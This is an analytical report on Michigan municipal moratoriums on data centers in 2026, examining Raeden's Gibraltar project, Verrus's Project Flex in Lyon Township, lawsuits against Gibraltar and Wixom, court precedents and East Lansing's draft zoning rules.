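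Bayram was probably right that the township could not reject a permitted use because people disliked it. His claim that the plan was already complete is less convincing. Verrus filed another version on a Monday in July, withdrew it the next day and prepared to resubmit it with more information on noise, lighting and the drainage pond. Nelson Abramson, Verrus's chief executive, said the company was going "well above and beyond" what the ordinance required. Perhaps the extra landscaping exceeded the requirements, but site plans ordinarily show where stormwater will go, so the commission had good reason to wait for that information.

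Verrus also offered the township $10 million, with $5 million for infrastructure, $3 million for education and job training, and $2 million for public safety. Related Digital had agreed to pay $14 million in Saline Township. Paul Lavoie, who lives near the site, called the Lyon Township offer a bribe and hoped the board would turn it down. Hopkins said the money was nothing compared with the effect on the children at nearby Dolsen Elementary.

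### After the moratorium's first deadline

Planners had expected to review the final site plan on August 24, but the review moved to a September 14 meeting, after the moratorium's original term had expired. The outcome of that meeting is unclear.

Project Flex had probably not received final approval by mid-October. On October 14, the Van Buren Township Planning Commission approved Google's final site plan by 5 votes to 1. *Township vote paves way for Michigan's second hyperscale data center* (House, 2026) ranked Google's project second in the state, after Saline Township's. Project Flex might well have ranked second instead if Lyon Township had already approved it. But House may have been counting only projects that had also secured their electricity, as Google's had two weeks before the vote.

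The Van Buren vote suggests that Lyon Township would approve Verrus's plan if it met the standards. Van Buren planners approved Google's 1,000 MW project despite strong opposition from residents (Smotrich-Barr, 2026, *Google wins zoning approval for huge data center near Detroit airport*). Neighbors were already complaining of construction noise and dust when the planners voted. If that construction is substantial and Google has its building permits, the company may have a vested right that Verrus lacks.

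It is also unclear whether Lyon Township's board extended its moratorium beyond September 8 or replaced it with new rules. If it did neither, data centers are still a permitted use on the township's industrial land, and another developer could win approval the way Verrus did, without a public hearing.

Delay hurts Verrus even if the company eventually wins. The township said that the site plan approval, once final, would last only until September 8, 2027, two years after the conditional vote. In early December 2026, that deadline was nine months away.

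## An application filed before the pause in Gibraltar

Lyon Township's board left Project Flex out of its moratorium. But a week later, on March 9, 2026, the Gibraltar City Council stopped the review of a site plan that the developer Raeden had already filed. Raeden had no approval and no vested right, although city officials had told the public that the zoning already allowed a data center on the site.

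Gibraltar has just under 5,000 residents. Raeden wanted to put a 100 MW inference data center, which the city calls Project Wall-I, in an existing building on former McLouth Steel property on West Jefferson Avenue. It planned to put a substation and other equipment next door, on the land where McLouth made steel from the early 1950s to 1996. That land is polluted and is now designated for cleanup under the federal Superfund program. Humbug Marsh, part of the Detroit River International Wildlife Refuge, is across the road.

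### From site plan to pause

The site plan notice on the City of Gibraltar's website is dated February 25. Officials said a data center was a "use by right" on the property, so the site plan went to the planning commission and the council had no vote. They took no position on the project but said the commission should be able to finish its review without "external or internal pressure", according to CBS News' *Data center group submits plans for facility in Gibraltar, city says*.

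On March 9, Raeden's co-founder and chief operating officer, Jason Green, presented the project to the council, which adopted a one-year moratorium the same night. The planning commission normally meets on the third Tuesday of the month, which was March 17. Councilmember Kathy LaPointe wanted to keep the commission from being rushed into a "fast-track decision". The moratorium stopped the commission's review for much the same reason that the city had been protecting it from pressure less than two weeks earlier.

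Raeden held its town hall anyway, on March 11. About 150 people came, and opponents protested outside beforehand. Green told WXYZ that the vote "wasn't the death of anything" and that the council only wanted to find out more. Inside, he invited people to say whatever they liked, including that he should leave and never come back. The City of Gibraltar's *Townhall Transcript* (2026), which was generated automatically and often confuses the speakers, records many people accepting the invitation.

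One early complaint was that Green would not name the companies that would put their computers in the building, because Raeden had signed nondisclosure agreements with them. Someone asked why a "faceless being" needed protection and called Raeden a middleman. Green more or less accepted the description, and compared his company to janitors who keep a building powered and cool for other people's machines. City Administrator Rachel Witherspoon told Planet Detroit that no city official had signed such a nondisclosure agreement.

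### The zoning, the ban and the waiver

Gibraltar's zoning code had no standards for data centers, but the city read it as allowing one on the site by right. According to the City of Gibraltar's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), the site is in the M-2 industrial district, which permits everything allowed in the lighter M-1 district, and M-1 permits "research and development facilities, technical centers and laboratories".

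That is a loose fit, because an inference data center does no research and only "technical centers" on the list comes close. A stricter reader could have concluded that the code did not allow data centers at all. But the city published its reading before the vote and still held to it on March 31, three weeks after the vote, so it would have trouble arguing otherwise in court.

The moratorium took effect immediately. It imposes a "blanket prohibition" on establishing, using or approving data centers in Gibraltar. Raeden had already submitted its plan, so the ban on approvals stopped the project. Councilmember Cody Dill confirmed to Planet Detroit that the pause covered Raeden's project as well as any others. The council can extend or shorten the moratorium.

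Calling the measure a "prohibition" was risky because Michigan's zoning act forbids total bans. The city's best defense is that the measure is limited to one year. The way the council adopted it may be a bigger problem. Baxtel's *Raeden Says Michigan Moratorium Unlawfully Halted Gibraltar Data Center Project* quotes Raeden's August complaint, which alleges that the council amended the zoning ordinance by resolution. If so, Gibraltar used a method that a federal judge rejected in Ellington Township.

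The moratorium also has a waiver clause. Like Orion Township's, it makes the pause easier to defend, but opponents of the data center thought it was a loophole. Gibraltar resident Lenore Bolthouse called the moratorium a step forward but disagreed with the waiver. She feared that the project was "still moving ahead, unbeknownst to many of us."

Her suspicion was reasonable, because a waiver most helps a developer that has already filed a plan, and Raeden was the only one known to have done so in Gibraltar. At the town hall, Green told Planet Detroit that he hoped to persuade the council to rescind the moratorium but might ask for a waiver instead.

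### Water, jobs and investment

Raeden had its best answers on water, although the figures changed. The city first announced that the cooling system would use 200 to 500 gallons a day. Green told the council on March 9 that the data center could use as much as 600. Two days later he said the water was for bathrooms, sinks and drinking, because the closed-loop cooling system would reuse its mixture of water and glycol, an antifreeze. By the end of March the city was again giving the figure as 200 to 500 gallons.

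At 500 gallons a day, the data center would use 182,500 gallons a year, less than 9% of the 2.12 million gallons that the building's current occupant used in 2025. The estimate may be low. If 200 people worked there, 500 gallons would give each of them 2.5 gallons a day, enough for about two flushes of an efficient toilet. The estimate also excludes the water needed to initially fill the loop. But even three times the estimate would be about a quarter of what the current occupant uses.

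In its *Introductory Presentation*, Raeden promises to use 0.01% of the water that "previously considered developments" at the site would have needed. For 500 gallons a day to be 0.01%, those developments would have needed 5 million gallons a day. They were never built, so this comparison is less useful than the city's comparison with the actual occupant.

Some residents cited water-use figures that were far too high for this design. One woman's figure of 110 million gallons a year would be plausible only for a data center cooled by evaporating water. A man who said he built chillers for a living had a better objection. He told Green that if water doesn't carry the heat off, fans have to blow it into the air. Green said that some of the cooling equipment would be outdoors. Raeden's slides nevertheless list the backup generators as "the only noise emitters on site", which is hard to believe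 of a building with 100 MW of computers to cool. Green said local rules limited noise to 55 decibels at the property line.

Green told the council that the project would create 60 to 200 permanent jobs, but told the town hall 60 to 100. The difference is whether vendors' employees count. According to Raeden's *Gibraltar Economic Impact*, Raeden would employ 60 to 100 people itself, and vendors would employ another 100 to maintain and support the site. In the introductory slides, the 200 includes part-time and "partner" jobs. The slides also give a range for each type of direct job, from engineers to security guards, and the low ends add up to 46, not 60. Raeden promised a minimum salary of $77,000. Even 46 jobs would exceed the 30 required for the state's tax exemption, if they met its other conditions.

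Raeden put its construction investment at more than $1 billion, while Green told the town hall the total could reach $2 billion. He did not explain the difference, but the larger figure may include the customers' computers. The company also expected to hire 500 to 700 union contractors for 12 to 18 months.

### Would tax revenue triple?

Raeden told Gibraltar that its data center would "more than triple" the city's tax revenue. Its slides show combined city and school taxes rising from $4,391,000 a year to $13,391,000. The starting figure combines $2,272,000 for the city's general fund and $2,119,000 for the schools, which Raeden took from the city's 2025–26 budget. The extra $9 million comes from four estimates, two for taxes that Raeden would pay and two for taxes on its customers' equipment. Each estimate is a range, and Raeden added the four highest figures. The four lowest add up to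 $5 million, which would bring the total to $9,391,000, roughly double the current revenue.

The city's information sheet cites an even lower estimate from the Anderson Economic Group, a consulting firm that modeled 100 MW data centers in Michigan. Neither Raeden nor the city commissioned the work.

| Added revenue per year | Raeden, low | Raeden, high | Anderson Economic Group |
|---|---|---|---|
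| City or "local authorities" | $2,000,000 | $4,000,000 | $628,500 |
| Schools | $3,000,000 | $5,000,000 | $2,304,000 |
| Total | $5,000,000 | $9,000,000 | $2,932,500 |

Anderson's figures are not specific to Gibraltar, and "local authorities" may not match the city's budget exactly. Still, Raeden's lowest estimate for the city is more than three times Anderson's $628,500. Anderson's figure would be a lot of money for a small city, equal to 28% of its current general fund taxes, but not enough to triple them.

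One reason to expect less tax revenue in some years is a debt from a previous owner's brownfield financing plan, which uses new property taxes from a redeveloped site to repay the cost of preparing it. Raeden acknowledges in a footnote that the city's taxes on the land and building would first pay off this debt. Until then, Gibraltar would depend mainly on the tax on movable equipment such as servers.

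The second reason is that equipment loses value. According to the city, assessors would tax new computers at 60% of their value in the first year and 8% by the seventh, so the tax on the same machines would fall by 87%. The schedule restarts when a company replaces its machines, which AI companies have reason to do often. But Anderson's 20-year totals, as the city reproduces them, are the annual figures multiplied by 20, so they leave out the rises and falls that the city warns about on the same page.

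Raeden's projection does not mention tax abatements and seems to assume full local taxes. This is reasonable because the city had offered no tax incentives and did not intend to. Green told the town hall that Raeden would still pay property taxes but would apply for the state's sales and use tax exemption. He said people should think he was "absolutely crazy" if he weren't interested in it. At 6%, the exemption would save about $60 million on every $1 billion of eligible spending. Most of that lost revenue would be the state's, not Gibraltar's.

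### Power from DTE, gas or diesel

The plans for electricity changed more than any other part of the project. The city first announced that the data center would take 100 MW from DTE, which had told officials it had the capacity. Raeden then promised in its slides that it would generate additional "non-nuclear power" and, together with DTE, supply more than the data center needed. Witherspoon said the fuel would be natural gas. Green told Planet Detroit that the gas equipment could go on the Superfund land. By August, according to Planet Detroit's account of the lawsuit, the data center would generate most of its own power.

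The 100 MW figure may not be final. When someone at the town hall asked Green to confirm it, he answered, "Initially, yes".

Green estimated that the site would need 30 to 35 diesel backup generators if each produced 4 MW. Twenty-five could supply 100 MW, so the others would be spares. Raeden planned to test them for 15 to 60 minutes a month and offered to let the city choose the time. Testing would run each generator for at most 12 hours a year, which would be a fairly small source of pollution.

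Green also suggested that the data center could switch to its generators when demand peaks on hot days, since DTE gives discounts to large customers who stop drawing power at those times. He said the program was optional, depended on the customer, and attracted very few data centers. Residents still had reason to ask about it, because the extra diesel exhaust would come in summer. In Virginia, concern about air pollution halted a similar proposal on a much larger scale. According to the city, Michigan's emissions rules require generators in regular use to meet the strictest federal standard but exempt those reserved for emergencies. Running the generators to relieve the grid could end their exemption.

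Generating power from gas could also complicate Raeden's tax plans. The $250 million minimum investment that Green mentioned is a condition of the tax exemption for enterprise data centers. According to the city, that exemption also requires clean energy for 90% of a data center's usage, though the city notes that the interpretation of this rule is unclear. A data center that burned gas for most of its power would probably struggle to meet it. Because Raeden plans to house other companies' computers, it might instead qualify for the older exemption for colocated data centers, which has no clean energy rule.

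### Who pays for the electricity?

At the town hall, Gregory Gaskin cited a CNBC report that data centers were driving up electricity bills around the country and asked why Gibraltar would be different. Green answered that many utilities had failed to protect their customers, but that DTE "now has a data center tariff". A tariff sets the rates and rules for a class of customers, and Green said this one made data centers pay more toward infrastructure than other businesses did.

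Matt Helms, a spokesperson for the Michigan Public Service Commission, told Planet Detroit that DTE had not yet filed such a tariff but would have to. So in March, Green was reassuring people with a protection that wasn't in place. The commission had approved power contracts for the Saline Township data center, but those contracts do not set terms for other sites.

Green's claims about the cost of connecting to the grid were better supported. He said Raeden would pay for an engineering study and then for any upgrades the study showed were needed. He gave $4.8 million as an example of what DTE might charge for upgrades, not including the cost of new lines and a substation. The city agreed that state law requires the developer to pay these costs.

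It is harder to say who will pay for new power plants. Douglas Jester, a consultant at 5 Lakes Energy, had told Planet Detroit that under the existing rules, households could end up paying for part of the generation needed only for data centers. Demand from data centers could also raise the wholesale price of electricity for everyone. Michigan's tax exemption law forbids subsidized rates that shift costs to households, but energy experts said it lacked specifics. In its information sheet, the city repeated DTE's assurance that data centers "cannot" harm residential customers, a stronger claim than the evidence supported.

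Green went further and argued that Raeden would lower other people's bills. Households use power unpredictably, while a data center uses a steady amount, which helps a utility spread its fixed costs over more sales. This argument is sound when a utility has spare capacity, but much weaker if the utity has to build plants to serve the new customer. It is also weaker under Raeden's later plan to make most of its own power, because the data center would buy less from DTE. That plan would ease Jester's worry about who pays for new plants, but it would move more of the exhaust to Gibraltar.

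Nick Manolias worried more about outages than rates. In August he told the council that a brief storm in early July had left the city without power for three or four days, and he doubted that the local system could also supply a data center. Raeden had promised that it and DTE would make sure Gibraltar never lacked energy. A new substation might help, but it would do little about storm damage to the lines along residential streets.

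### A steel site beside a marsh

People who object to data centers on farmland often suggest old industrial sites instead, and the Gibraltar property is one. The project would reuse an existing building on land that has been industrial for decades, so no farmland would be lost. Raeden said in its slides that reusing the building's shell would cut carbon emissions by 50% to 75%, which can only refer to emissions from construction. Green said the company examines 200 or more sites for every one it develops. He liked this building's high ceilings, and the railroad and Superfund land that separated the property from its neighbors on some sides.

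The site now houses a steel processing business, though. Ferragon Corp., the ultimate parent of the building's owner, Cal Realty, bought the property in 2015. Green said it had been for sale for quite some time without attracting a buyer, and the city feared that it would become vacant and a burden on the police and fire departments. That is a good reason to find a new use for the building. But the data center should be compared with today's steel processor, not with the mill that closed in 1996, and it would clearly need more electricity than the processor does.

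Raeden's promises about cleanup were inconsistent. Its slides said it would "immediately clean up and remediate" the building and site. The city told residents that Raeden also intended to remediate the Superfund land if it could buy that land. Planet Detroit, after correcting its story, reported that Raeden did not intend a full cleanup and that the land would be capped. Capping covers contaminated ground to keep people and rainwater away from it. It can be a legitimate way to contain pollution, but it would disappoint residents who expected the contamination to be removed.

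The other neighbor is the marsh, which joined the refuge in 2004 after local people blocked a development there. At the town hall, a refuge employee described osprey nests on a tower on Raeden's proposed site and a new bunkhouse for temporary staff across the road. The employee asked whether Green had spoken to the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service. Green said his engineers had, but he had not. By the end of March, the city was reporting that Raeden was talking directly with the refuge.

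Ashley Perry, who co-founded the protest group Indivisible: Downriver United 734, argued that Raeden would merely replace one heavy industry with another that strained power, water and wildlife. Her claim about water conflicts with the figures. Her case on power and air is much stronger, because Raeden's slides omit the size of the gas plant, which is needed to estimate its emissions.

Emily Coaker, a health care worker with asthma, cited a Harvard study of a proposed data center complex in Virginia with a 3,500 MW gas plant. That is 35 times Raeden's stated demand, so the study's results don't apply directly to Gibraltar, but gas turbines and diesel engines emit the same kinds of pollutants at any size. The city's information sheet is confusing about the health risks. According to the sheet, there is "no scientific evidence" directly linking data centers to health problems among neighbors,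 yet diesel backup generators are a source of the best documented risk, and high, prolonged exposure to diesel exhaust can raise the risk of cancer.

Raeden would need a state air permit, which Green expected to take nine months to a year, about as long as the moratorium. The company could have worked on the permit during the pause, but it had less reason to spend the money because its agreement to buy the building depended on approval of the data center.

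### From March to August

On March 23, in the first weeks of the pause, the council approved a proposal from the planning firm McKenna to write zoning requirements for data centers, according to the City of Gibraltar's *Data Center FAQ* (2026). McKenna also runs the city's building department. The requirements could make some of Raeden's assurances about noise and generators binding. The company had said it was willing to publish its cleanup plans and the results of sound audits, and the city was trying to get commitments in writing. Officials told residents that the city could not legally ask for a community benefit agreement, in which a developer pays for local projects, though Raeden's slides offered to fund the city's annual marshmallow drop.

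It is unclear whether Raeden ever asked for a waiver. Planet Detroit's August story about the dispute does not mention a request or a refusal. This could matter in court, because a judge may ask whether a developer tried the available exemptions before suing. By August, the company's position was that it shouldn't have needed a waiver, because it had applied in good faith under the existing rules and was entitled to a decision under them.

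When Planet Detroit asked Green about a lawsuit in March, he said he disliked litigation and that without community support there was "no reason for us to be here". Raeden and Cal Realty sued the city on August 17, with almost seven months of the moratorium left.

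## The lawsuits against Gibraltar and Wixom

Raeden's lawsuit against Gibraltar was the second in August 2026 against a Michigan city that had paused data centers in March. The developer Wixom Industrial One had sued Wixom on August 7, ten days before Raeden filed. Both cases went to the federal court for eastern Michigan, where Judge Thomas Ludington had voided Ellington Township's wind moratorium in 2018. Ellington's board had imposed its moratorium by resolution, as Wixom's council did, and Raeden alleges that Gibraltar's council did too.

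The two cities' moratoriums are so alike that they probably came from the same template. Each imposes a "blanket prohibition" on data centers, takes effect immediately and lets the council grant a waiver.

### Raeden's complaint

Raeden and Cal Realty, which owns the building, allege that the council aimed the moratorium at their project, as Maycock reported in *Moratorium fight* (2026). As evidence, they cite the moratorium's "timing, text, and surrounding circumstances", according to a passage of the complaint that Baxtel took from CBS News' *Data center developer accuses Gibraltar city officials of unlawfully imposing 1-year moratorium* (2026). They also argue that the city's charter does not let the council amend the zoning ordinance by resolution. They say that a citywide ban on the "establishment and use" of data centers treats every zoning district as unsuitable, which would break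 the state's rule against total bans.

The claim about the resolution is the strongest because Ludington accepted a very similar claim. The total ban claim is weaker because the pause is temporary, and Raeden would still have to demonstrate a need for data centers in the area.

Carli Petrus reported for WXYZ that Jason Green, Raeden's co-founder, described the companies' aim as restarting the city's review under its existing code, not avoiding it. Raeden's spokesperson, Kenyatta Mitchell, told Planet Detroit that the central question was whether an application that meets all the criteria and was "submitted in good faith, under existing rules" gets the review that the city's ordinance requires. The planning commission never got to decide whether Raeden's application meets those criteria.

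The case went to Judge Robert White. City Administrator Rachel Witherspoon declined to discuss it, and council members did not mention it at their meeting on August 24. Allnutt reported in *Gibraltar faces data center developer lawsuit after city passes moratorium* (2026) that the city had not answered the complaint by August 25, though federal rules usually give a defendant at least 21 days to respond. It is unclear whether the city has since answered or White has ruled on anything.

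Kathy Yakesch, who has lived in Gibraltar for more than 20 years, told Petrus that she had mixed feelings about the data center but that a small town "can't fight that".

### Wixom's waiver

The Wixom council adopted its resolution on March 24 by 6 votes to 0, with one member absent. The resolution, published by the City of Wixom, stops the city from considering or approving data centers for six months. The council can extend the pause or end it early, and the pause ends automatically if the city passes an ordinance regulating data centers.

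Wixom's resolution carefully distinguishes data centers from the "data processing" that the city's code already permitted, because they may have "different characteristics and land use impacts". The city can therefore argue that its code never allowed data centers, which Gibraltar cannot easily do. The resolution also lists the "productive and healthy development of data centers" among its aims and suggests that the city might designate areas for them, which helps the city answer a charge of exclusionary zoning. However, it gives ten reasons for the pause without any figures for noise, water or power.

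The developer, run by Dennis Griffin, had assembled 54 acres on South Wixom Road for an industrial park. It proposed a data center instead after the Sansone Group, a Missouri real estate firm, approached it, according to *Developer Sues City of Wixom Over Data Center Moratorium* (Rajkovic, 2026), which summarizes a Crain's Detroit report. The developer's rough site plan showed three buildings totaling 519,400 square feet, less than a third of the floor space of Project Flex in Lyon Township.

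The council took up a draft amendment on data centers on July 14 (Burney, *Wixom residents to weigh in on data center ordinance*, 2026). That month it also refused to exempt the developer from the moratorium (WHMI, *Wixom City Council Denies Request for Waiver to Data Center Moratorium*). Under the resolution, the council may grant a waiver only if it finds that the waiver "would not impact the health, safety, and welfare of the City". That finding is hard to make while the city is still studying what those impacts are. Orion Township, whose resolution survived in court in 2009, gave applicants a hearing at which they could show that the pause was interfering with their constitutional rights. Wixom can argue that the waiver was for minor cases and that a half-million-square-foot campus was the kind of project it had paused to study.

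About three weeks later, Wixom Industrial One sued. The company accuses the council of breaking the state zoning act by adopting the moratorium after public opinion turned against the project, although the land was already zoned for a data center. It also alleges that the city used the developer's own site plan to draft rules so restrictive that nobody could build a data center there.

The council asked for a review of its data center rules four months before the moratorium, which counts against the first accusation. The developer may already have been talking to the city by then, but the request shows that work on the rules came first. A city that is writing standards for setbacks and noise also has good reason to test them on a real proposal, such as the developer's site plan. Choosing the limits *because* they ruled out these three buildings would be different, but the developer would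 need evidence that the city did so.

Rajkovic mentions only the state zoning act. But federal courts don't hear disputes purely about state law when both sides come from the same state, so the Michigan developer probably also accuses the city of violating the U.S. Constitution. If the developer wins on a constitutional claim, Wixom could also have to pay its attorneys' fees, which plaintiffs can usually recover in such cases.

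Wixom Industrial One is asking the court for more than Raeden is. According to WXYZ, the company says it has spent tens of thousands of dollars on proposals and wants a judge to lift the moratorium and force the project forward. Michigan judges order officials to act only when the law gives those officials a clear duty and no discretion. Reviewing a complete application might meet that test, but approving a rough plan would not.

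In August, with about a month of the moratorium left, the council began reviewing the proposed zoning changes. It was considering finishing them and ending the moratorium early, which could resolve the lawsuit, according to an MLive report cited by Planet Detroit. New rules would remove any need for a judge to lift the moratorium, but the developer could still challenge the rules or ask for damages. The moratorium was due to expire on September 24 anyway, 48 days after the developer sued. It is unclear whether the two sides have since settled.

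### Can a city pause an application it already has?

The developers' best argument is that a city has to follow its zoning ordinance until it lawfully changes that ordinance. If a council can suspend its duty to approve compliant site plans whenever a project becomes unpopular, the duty protects only developers whose projects nobody opposes.

The evidence that Gibraltar's council was thinking of Raeden is strong. The council voted on the night Green presented the project, eight days before the planning commission's usual meeting date. But Brian Connolly, who teaches at the University of Michigan, told Planet Detroit that local governments naturally wait to adopt a moratorium until there is some threat of the new use coming. Few moratoriums would survive if reacting to a proposal were enough to invalidate them.

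The cities' best argument is that a moratorium is milder than changing the zoning. Raeden had no vested right, so Gibraltar could have changed its zoning while the application was pending and applied the new rules to it, rather than pausing for a year to decide what those rules should be. Courts also presume that zoning is valid. The law firm Dalton and Tomich cites a 2010 Michigan Supreme Court case, *Kyser v. Kasson Township*, under which a challenger must show that an ordinance is "an arbitrary and unreasonable restriction" on the use of the property.

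This argument is sound but incomplete, because a city has to change its zoning by the procedure in the zoning act, which includes a hearing with at least 15 days' notice. Gibraltar's biggest legal problem is how quickly it acted. Its site plan notice is dated February 25, and the council voted on March 9, 12 days later. If the city started work on the moratorium only after posting that notice, it could not have followed the procedure before the vote. But if it had waited, the planning commission might have approved Raeden's plan first.

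Wixom is in a better legal position than Gibraltar. Its pause was shorter than the one Orion Township successfully defended, and the developer there seems to have had only a rough plan. Gibraltar's pause lasts a year and stopped a pending application, while Orion's deferred only new ones.

### Have hasty moratoriums been losing in court?

Neither Wixom nor Gibraltar had lost in court by August 25, when Joe McManus, the supervisor of Garfield Township, said that municipalities with "knee-jerk" moratoriums were losing in court because they had skipped steps. The Wixom suit was then 18 days old and the Gibraltar suit was eight days old. Earlier Michigan rulings on other kinds of development give his claim some support.

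| Case | What the municipality paused | How it did so | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Krajenke Buick Sales v. Kopkowski* (1948) | Not a pause, but temporary rules for building permits | Council measure outside the zoning procedure | Void |
| *Heritage Hill v. Grand Rapids* (1973) | Demolition permits | Building code amendment | Allowed, as not a zoning measure |
| *Dan & Jan Clark v. Orion Township* (2009) | Development and rezoning applications | Resolution with a waiver | Upheld |
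| *Tuscola Wind III v. Ellington Township* (2018) | Wind farms | Resolution | Void |
| *Sandstone Creek Solar v. Benton Township* (2021) | Large solar farms | Interim zoning ordinance | No order blocking it; two claims revived |
| *Algonquin Power v. Speaker Township* (trial ruling, 2024) | Wind farms | Ordinance adopted outside the zoning procedure | Void; appeal moot |

The Speaker Township case is the closest to Raeden's. Liberty Power had applied to build a wind farm in the Sanilac County township, which had scheduled a public hearing for December 2023. The township board then held a special meeting, adopted a six-month moratorium and canceled the hearing. According to the Michigan Court of Appeals' *Algonquin Power (MI Energy Developments), LLC v Township of Speaker* (2025), the trial judge followed Ludington in treating the moratorium as zoning. The judge voided the moratorium and gave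 the township 90 days to consider the application.

The judge also found that the moratorium had no legitimate purpose, because the township defended it in court by citing a change in state law that it had not cited when it adopted the pause. Councils therefore have good cause to record their real reasons at the start. Wixom has ten reasons on record.

Speaker Township appealed and asked the higher court to settle the question for all municipalities, since they often adopt moratoriums outside the zoning procedure. In June 2025 the court dismissed the appeal as moot because it was not persuaded that the problem was likely to recur or was publicly significant. A year later, Michigan Public counted at least 52 Michigan communities with data center moratoriums. If the court had ruled, many of those councils would have known which procedure to use.

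McManus was right about why moratoriums lose in court, but he exaggerated how often they do. The two recent losses were six years apart, and both involved wind farms. No Michigan court was known to have struck down a data center moratorium when he spoke.

Connolly told Planet Detroit that moratoriums usually hold up when a town adopts them in response to a new land use, but that towns get into trouble if they extend them indefinitely. The two losses are consistent with this. In its Ellington ruling, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan cited several cases that towns had won, including a 2006 case about a moratorium in Rockwood, near Gibraltar. But the developers in those cases had argued that the pause violated the U.S. Constitution, which Ludington called "entirely different" from asking whether a board had validly adopted the pause under state law.

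Michael Homier, a municipal lawyer, told Michigan Public that using a moratorium to write rules for a new land use is perfectly reasonable. He also drafted the Ellington moratorium, according to the wind company's complaint. Ludington never decided whether the township had a good reason for a pause, so Homier's general advice may still be sound.

Courts in other states have begun to rule on data center moratoriums. In September 2026, a California court struck down Imperial County's moratorium because the county had not shown the current and immediate threat that California requires for an emergency moratorium (Dodd, *Imperial County judge rules on data center freeze*, 2026). In October, a federal judge in Tennessee dismissed most of the developer DC BLOX's suit against Nashville's moratorium (Akers, *Federal Judge Dismisses DC BLOX Lawsuit Against Metro*), partly because the company was inconsistent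 about which property right it was claiming (Law360, *Tenn. Judge Tosses Developer's Data Centers Moratorium Suit*).

Neither ruling decides anything about Michigan law. The Nashville ruling depended on how one company had written its complaint, and the judge left the company free to try again. The California court applied a state requirement for emergency moratoriums, while Michigan has no statute on local moratoriums.

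### What the developers could win

Even a developer that clearly wins its lawsuit might get only a review of its application. During its lawsuit, Ellington Township adopted stricter wind rules and told the company it would apply them to the pending request, according to *Municipal Law News*, published by Foster Swift, the firm that had advised the township. Speaker Township held its hearing as ordered and rejected Liberty Power's application on August 2, 2024. Four days later, voters approved a new wind moratorium, this time as a zoning amendment.

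A review would help Raeden more than it helped the wind companies. The wind companies needed special land use permits, which give officials more discretion, while Gibraltar treated a data center as permitted by right. To reject Raeden's plan, planners would have to find a written standard that it failed to meet.

Raeden also has reason to hurry, because Michigan courts normally apply the zoning in force when they decide a case. The Court of Appeals revisited this rule and its bad-faith exception in a 2021 mining dispute, according to the State Bar of Michigan's *Metamora Twp. v. American Aggregates of MI, Inc* (2021). If Gibraltar's council adopts its planned data center requirements before White rules, Raeden will probably have to prove bad faith to have its plan judged under the old code.

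A quick order blocking a moratorium may be hard to get while a lawsuit is pending. In *Sandstone Creek Solar, LLC v Township of Benton* (2021), the Michigan Court of Appeals refused to block a solar moratorium because money can usually make up for economic losses later, according to Detroit Business Law. The court also noted that when the company acquired its interest in the land, it knew the county's zoning did not yet address solar farms. Raeden could answer that Gibraltar had publicly said its zoning allowed data centers, and that Raeden stands to lose a particular building because its purchase agreement depends on approval.

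Connolly suspects Raeden sued mainly to bring the city to the negotiating table. Gibraltar could have to pay damages and attorneys' fees if it lost, and it collects only about $2.3 million a year in taxes for its general fund. Connolly also suggested the suit might be a "placeholder" that Raeden could amend if the city adopts rules the company dislikes. Mitchell said the suit was about a process and not directed at the community. Both accounts could be true, since a company that really wants a review can also use a lawsuit as leverage.

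A settlement could also give Gibraltar local benefits that it cannot otherwise demand, as Saline Township's settlement did. Nick Manolias, the resident who worried about power outages, told the Gibraltar council that if it lost, it should hold the companies to a strict contract. The city would have more bargaining power if it negotiated before losing.

Connolly expects a win for the developers to make other municipalities more cautious about moratoriums. The ruling would not legally require them to be, because a federal trial judge's reading of state law does not bind Michigan's courts, as Michigan State University's *Selected Planning and Zoning Decisions* (2025) explains. But a township attorney advising a board on the risk of a lawsuit would certainly mention the ruling.

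Gibraltar's moratorium expires in March 2027 unless the council changes the date. If the case is still open then, Raeden may be able to get its review without a court order, and the two sides would then argue only about damages and which rules apply.

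## Zoning rules written during the pause in East Lansing and elsewhere

A city that pauses data centers to write zoning rules eventually has to write them, and a judge may ask how much progress it has made. East Lansing, home of Michigan State University, had no application pending when its council voted for a pause on March 17, 2026, so its planners could work without pressure from a developer. They still needed more than the six months the council gave them. Wixom, which did have a developer, published a full draft in June. Mason, a small city south of Lansing, had adopted its rules in February and repealed them on March 16.

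### East Lansing's two six-month pauses

The agenda item for the East Lansing vote said the zoning code did not adequately consider how data centers might affect the environment, public health and safety, or "community character and aesthetics", according to East Lansing Info's *East Lansing Council Delays Vote on Apartment, Places Moratorium on Data Centers*. City Attorney Steven Joppich said staff had reviewed the ordinance and were not sure how they would process an application if one arrived.

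The vote was unanimous, but Councilmember Kerry Ebersole Singh worried about what the city might give up. East Lansing was starting its budget season with a large deficit, and she said that data centers could broaden the tax base and that some developers offered "pretty significant community benefit packages". WKAR reported that staff agreed to tell the council about any informal inquiries so that members could discuss ending the pause early. By October the city had received "quite a few inquiries" but no formal application, and the council had extended the pause.

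The planning commission had until September 17 to finish its study and make recommendations, according to FOX 47 News' *East Lansing Reviews Data Center Zoning Laws* (2026). Resident Danita Brandt told the station she expected thorough discussion and "all the numbers" before any decision. When asked whether she would welcome a perfect data center that did no environmental harm, she called the idea an oxymoron.

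Most of the work went to an internal workgroup that met every two weeks. East Lansing Info's *East Lansing Weighs Data Center Rules Ahead of Moratorium Deadline* lists its members as representatives of the planning and public works departments, the Commission on the Environment and the Planning Commission. In May, Principal Planner Landon Bartley described three main types of data center to the Planning Commission: enterprise, colocation (rented space) and hyperscale. Residents were mainly worried about hyperscale. The types overlap, since a company can use its hyperscale center itself or rent it out. Neighbors will care much more about a building's size and noise than about who owns the servers. The workgroup later sorted data centers by floor area instead.

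Bartley's staff also looked for places in the city where a data center could go and found "essentially nowhere". East Lansing's two industrial zones cover about eight parcels.

He hoped to bring recommendations to the council on July 21. In August, staff presented a preliminary report and asked for time to consult experts, and the council extended the moratorium by six months, to March 17, 2027. Mayor Erik Altmann said the city would avoid the backlash seen in some nearby communities by proposing stricter requirements from the start (Roth, 2026, *East Lansing extends data center moratorium as it plans zoning changes*). Staff then showed draft wording to two Michigan State professors, Erik Nordman and Jean Hardy, who were generally positive but pointed out inconsistencies and suggested treating small and large data centers differently (East Lansing Info, *East Lansing Plans 'Data Week' Ahead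 of Proposed Data Center Regulations*).

The workgroup previewed its proposals at a community meeting on October 22, which East Lansing Info's *New Data Center Regulations Previewed at Community Meeting* describes. The proposals would allow data centers only in the two industrial zones. "Micro" centers would have less than 10,000 square feet of floor space, "standard" centers less than 250,000 and hyperscale centers less than 500,000. For comparison, a city employee said the Meijer superstore on Lake Lansing Road has 221,000 square feet.

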